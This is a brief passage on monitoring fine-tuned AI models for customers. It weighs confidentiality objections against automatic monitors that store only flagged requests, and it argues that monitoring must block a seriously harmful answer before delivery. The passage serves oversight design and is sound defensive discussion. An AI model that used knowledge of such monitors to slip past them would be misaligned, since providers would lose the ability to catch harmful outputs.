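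Some customers pay for fine-tuning because their data is confidential, and they may object to anyone reading their traffic. An automatic monitor that stores only flagged requests would be less intrusive, though a person would still have to read some of them. Monitoring also begins only after the provider has released the model, so if a single answer could do serious harm, the monitor has to block it before the customer sees it.
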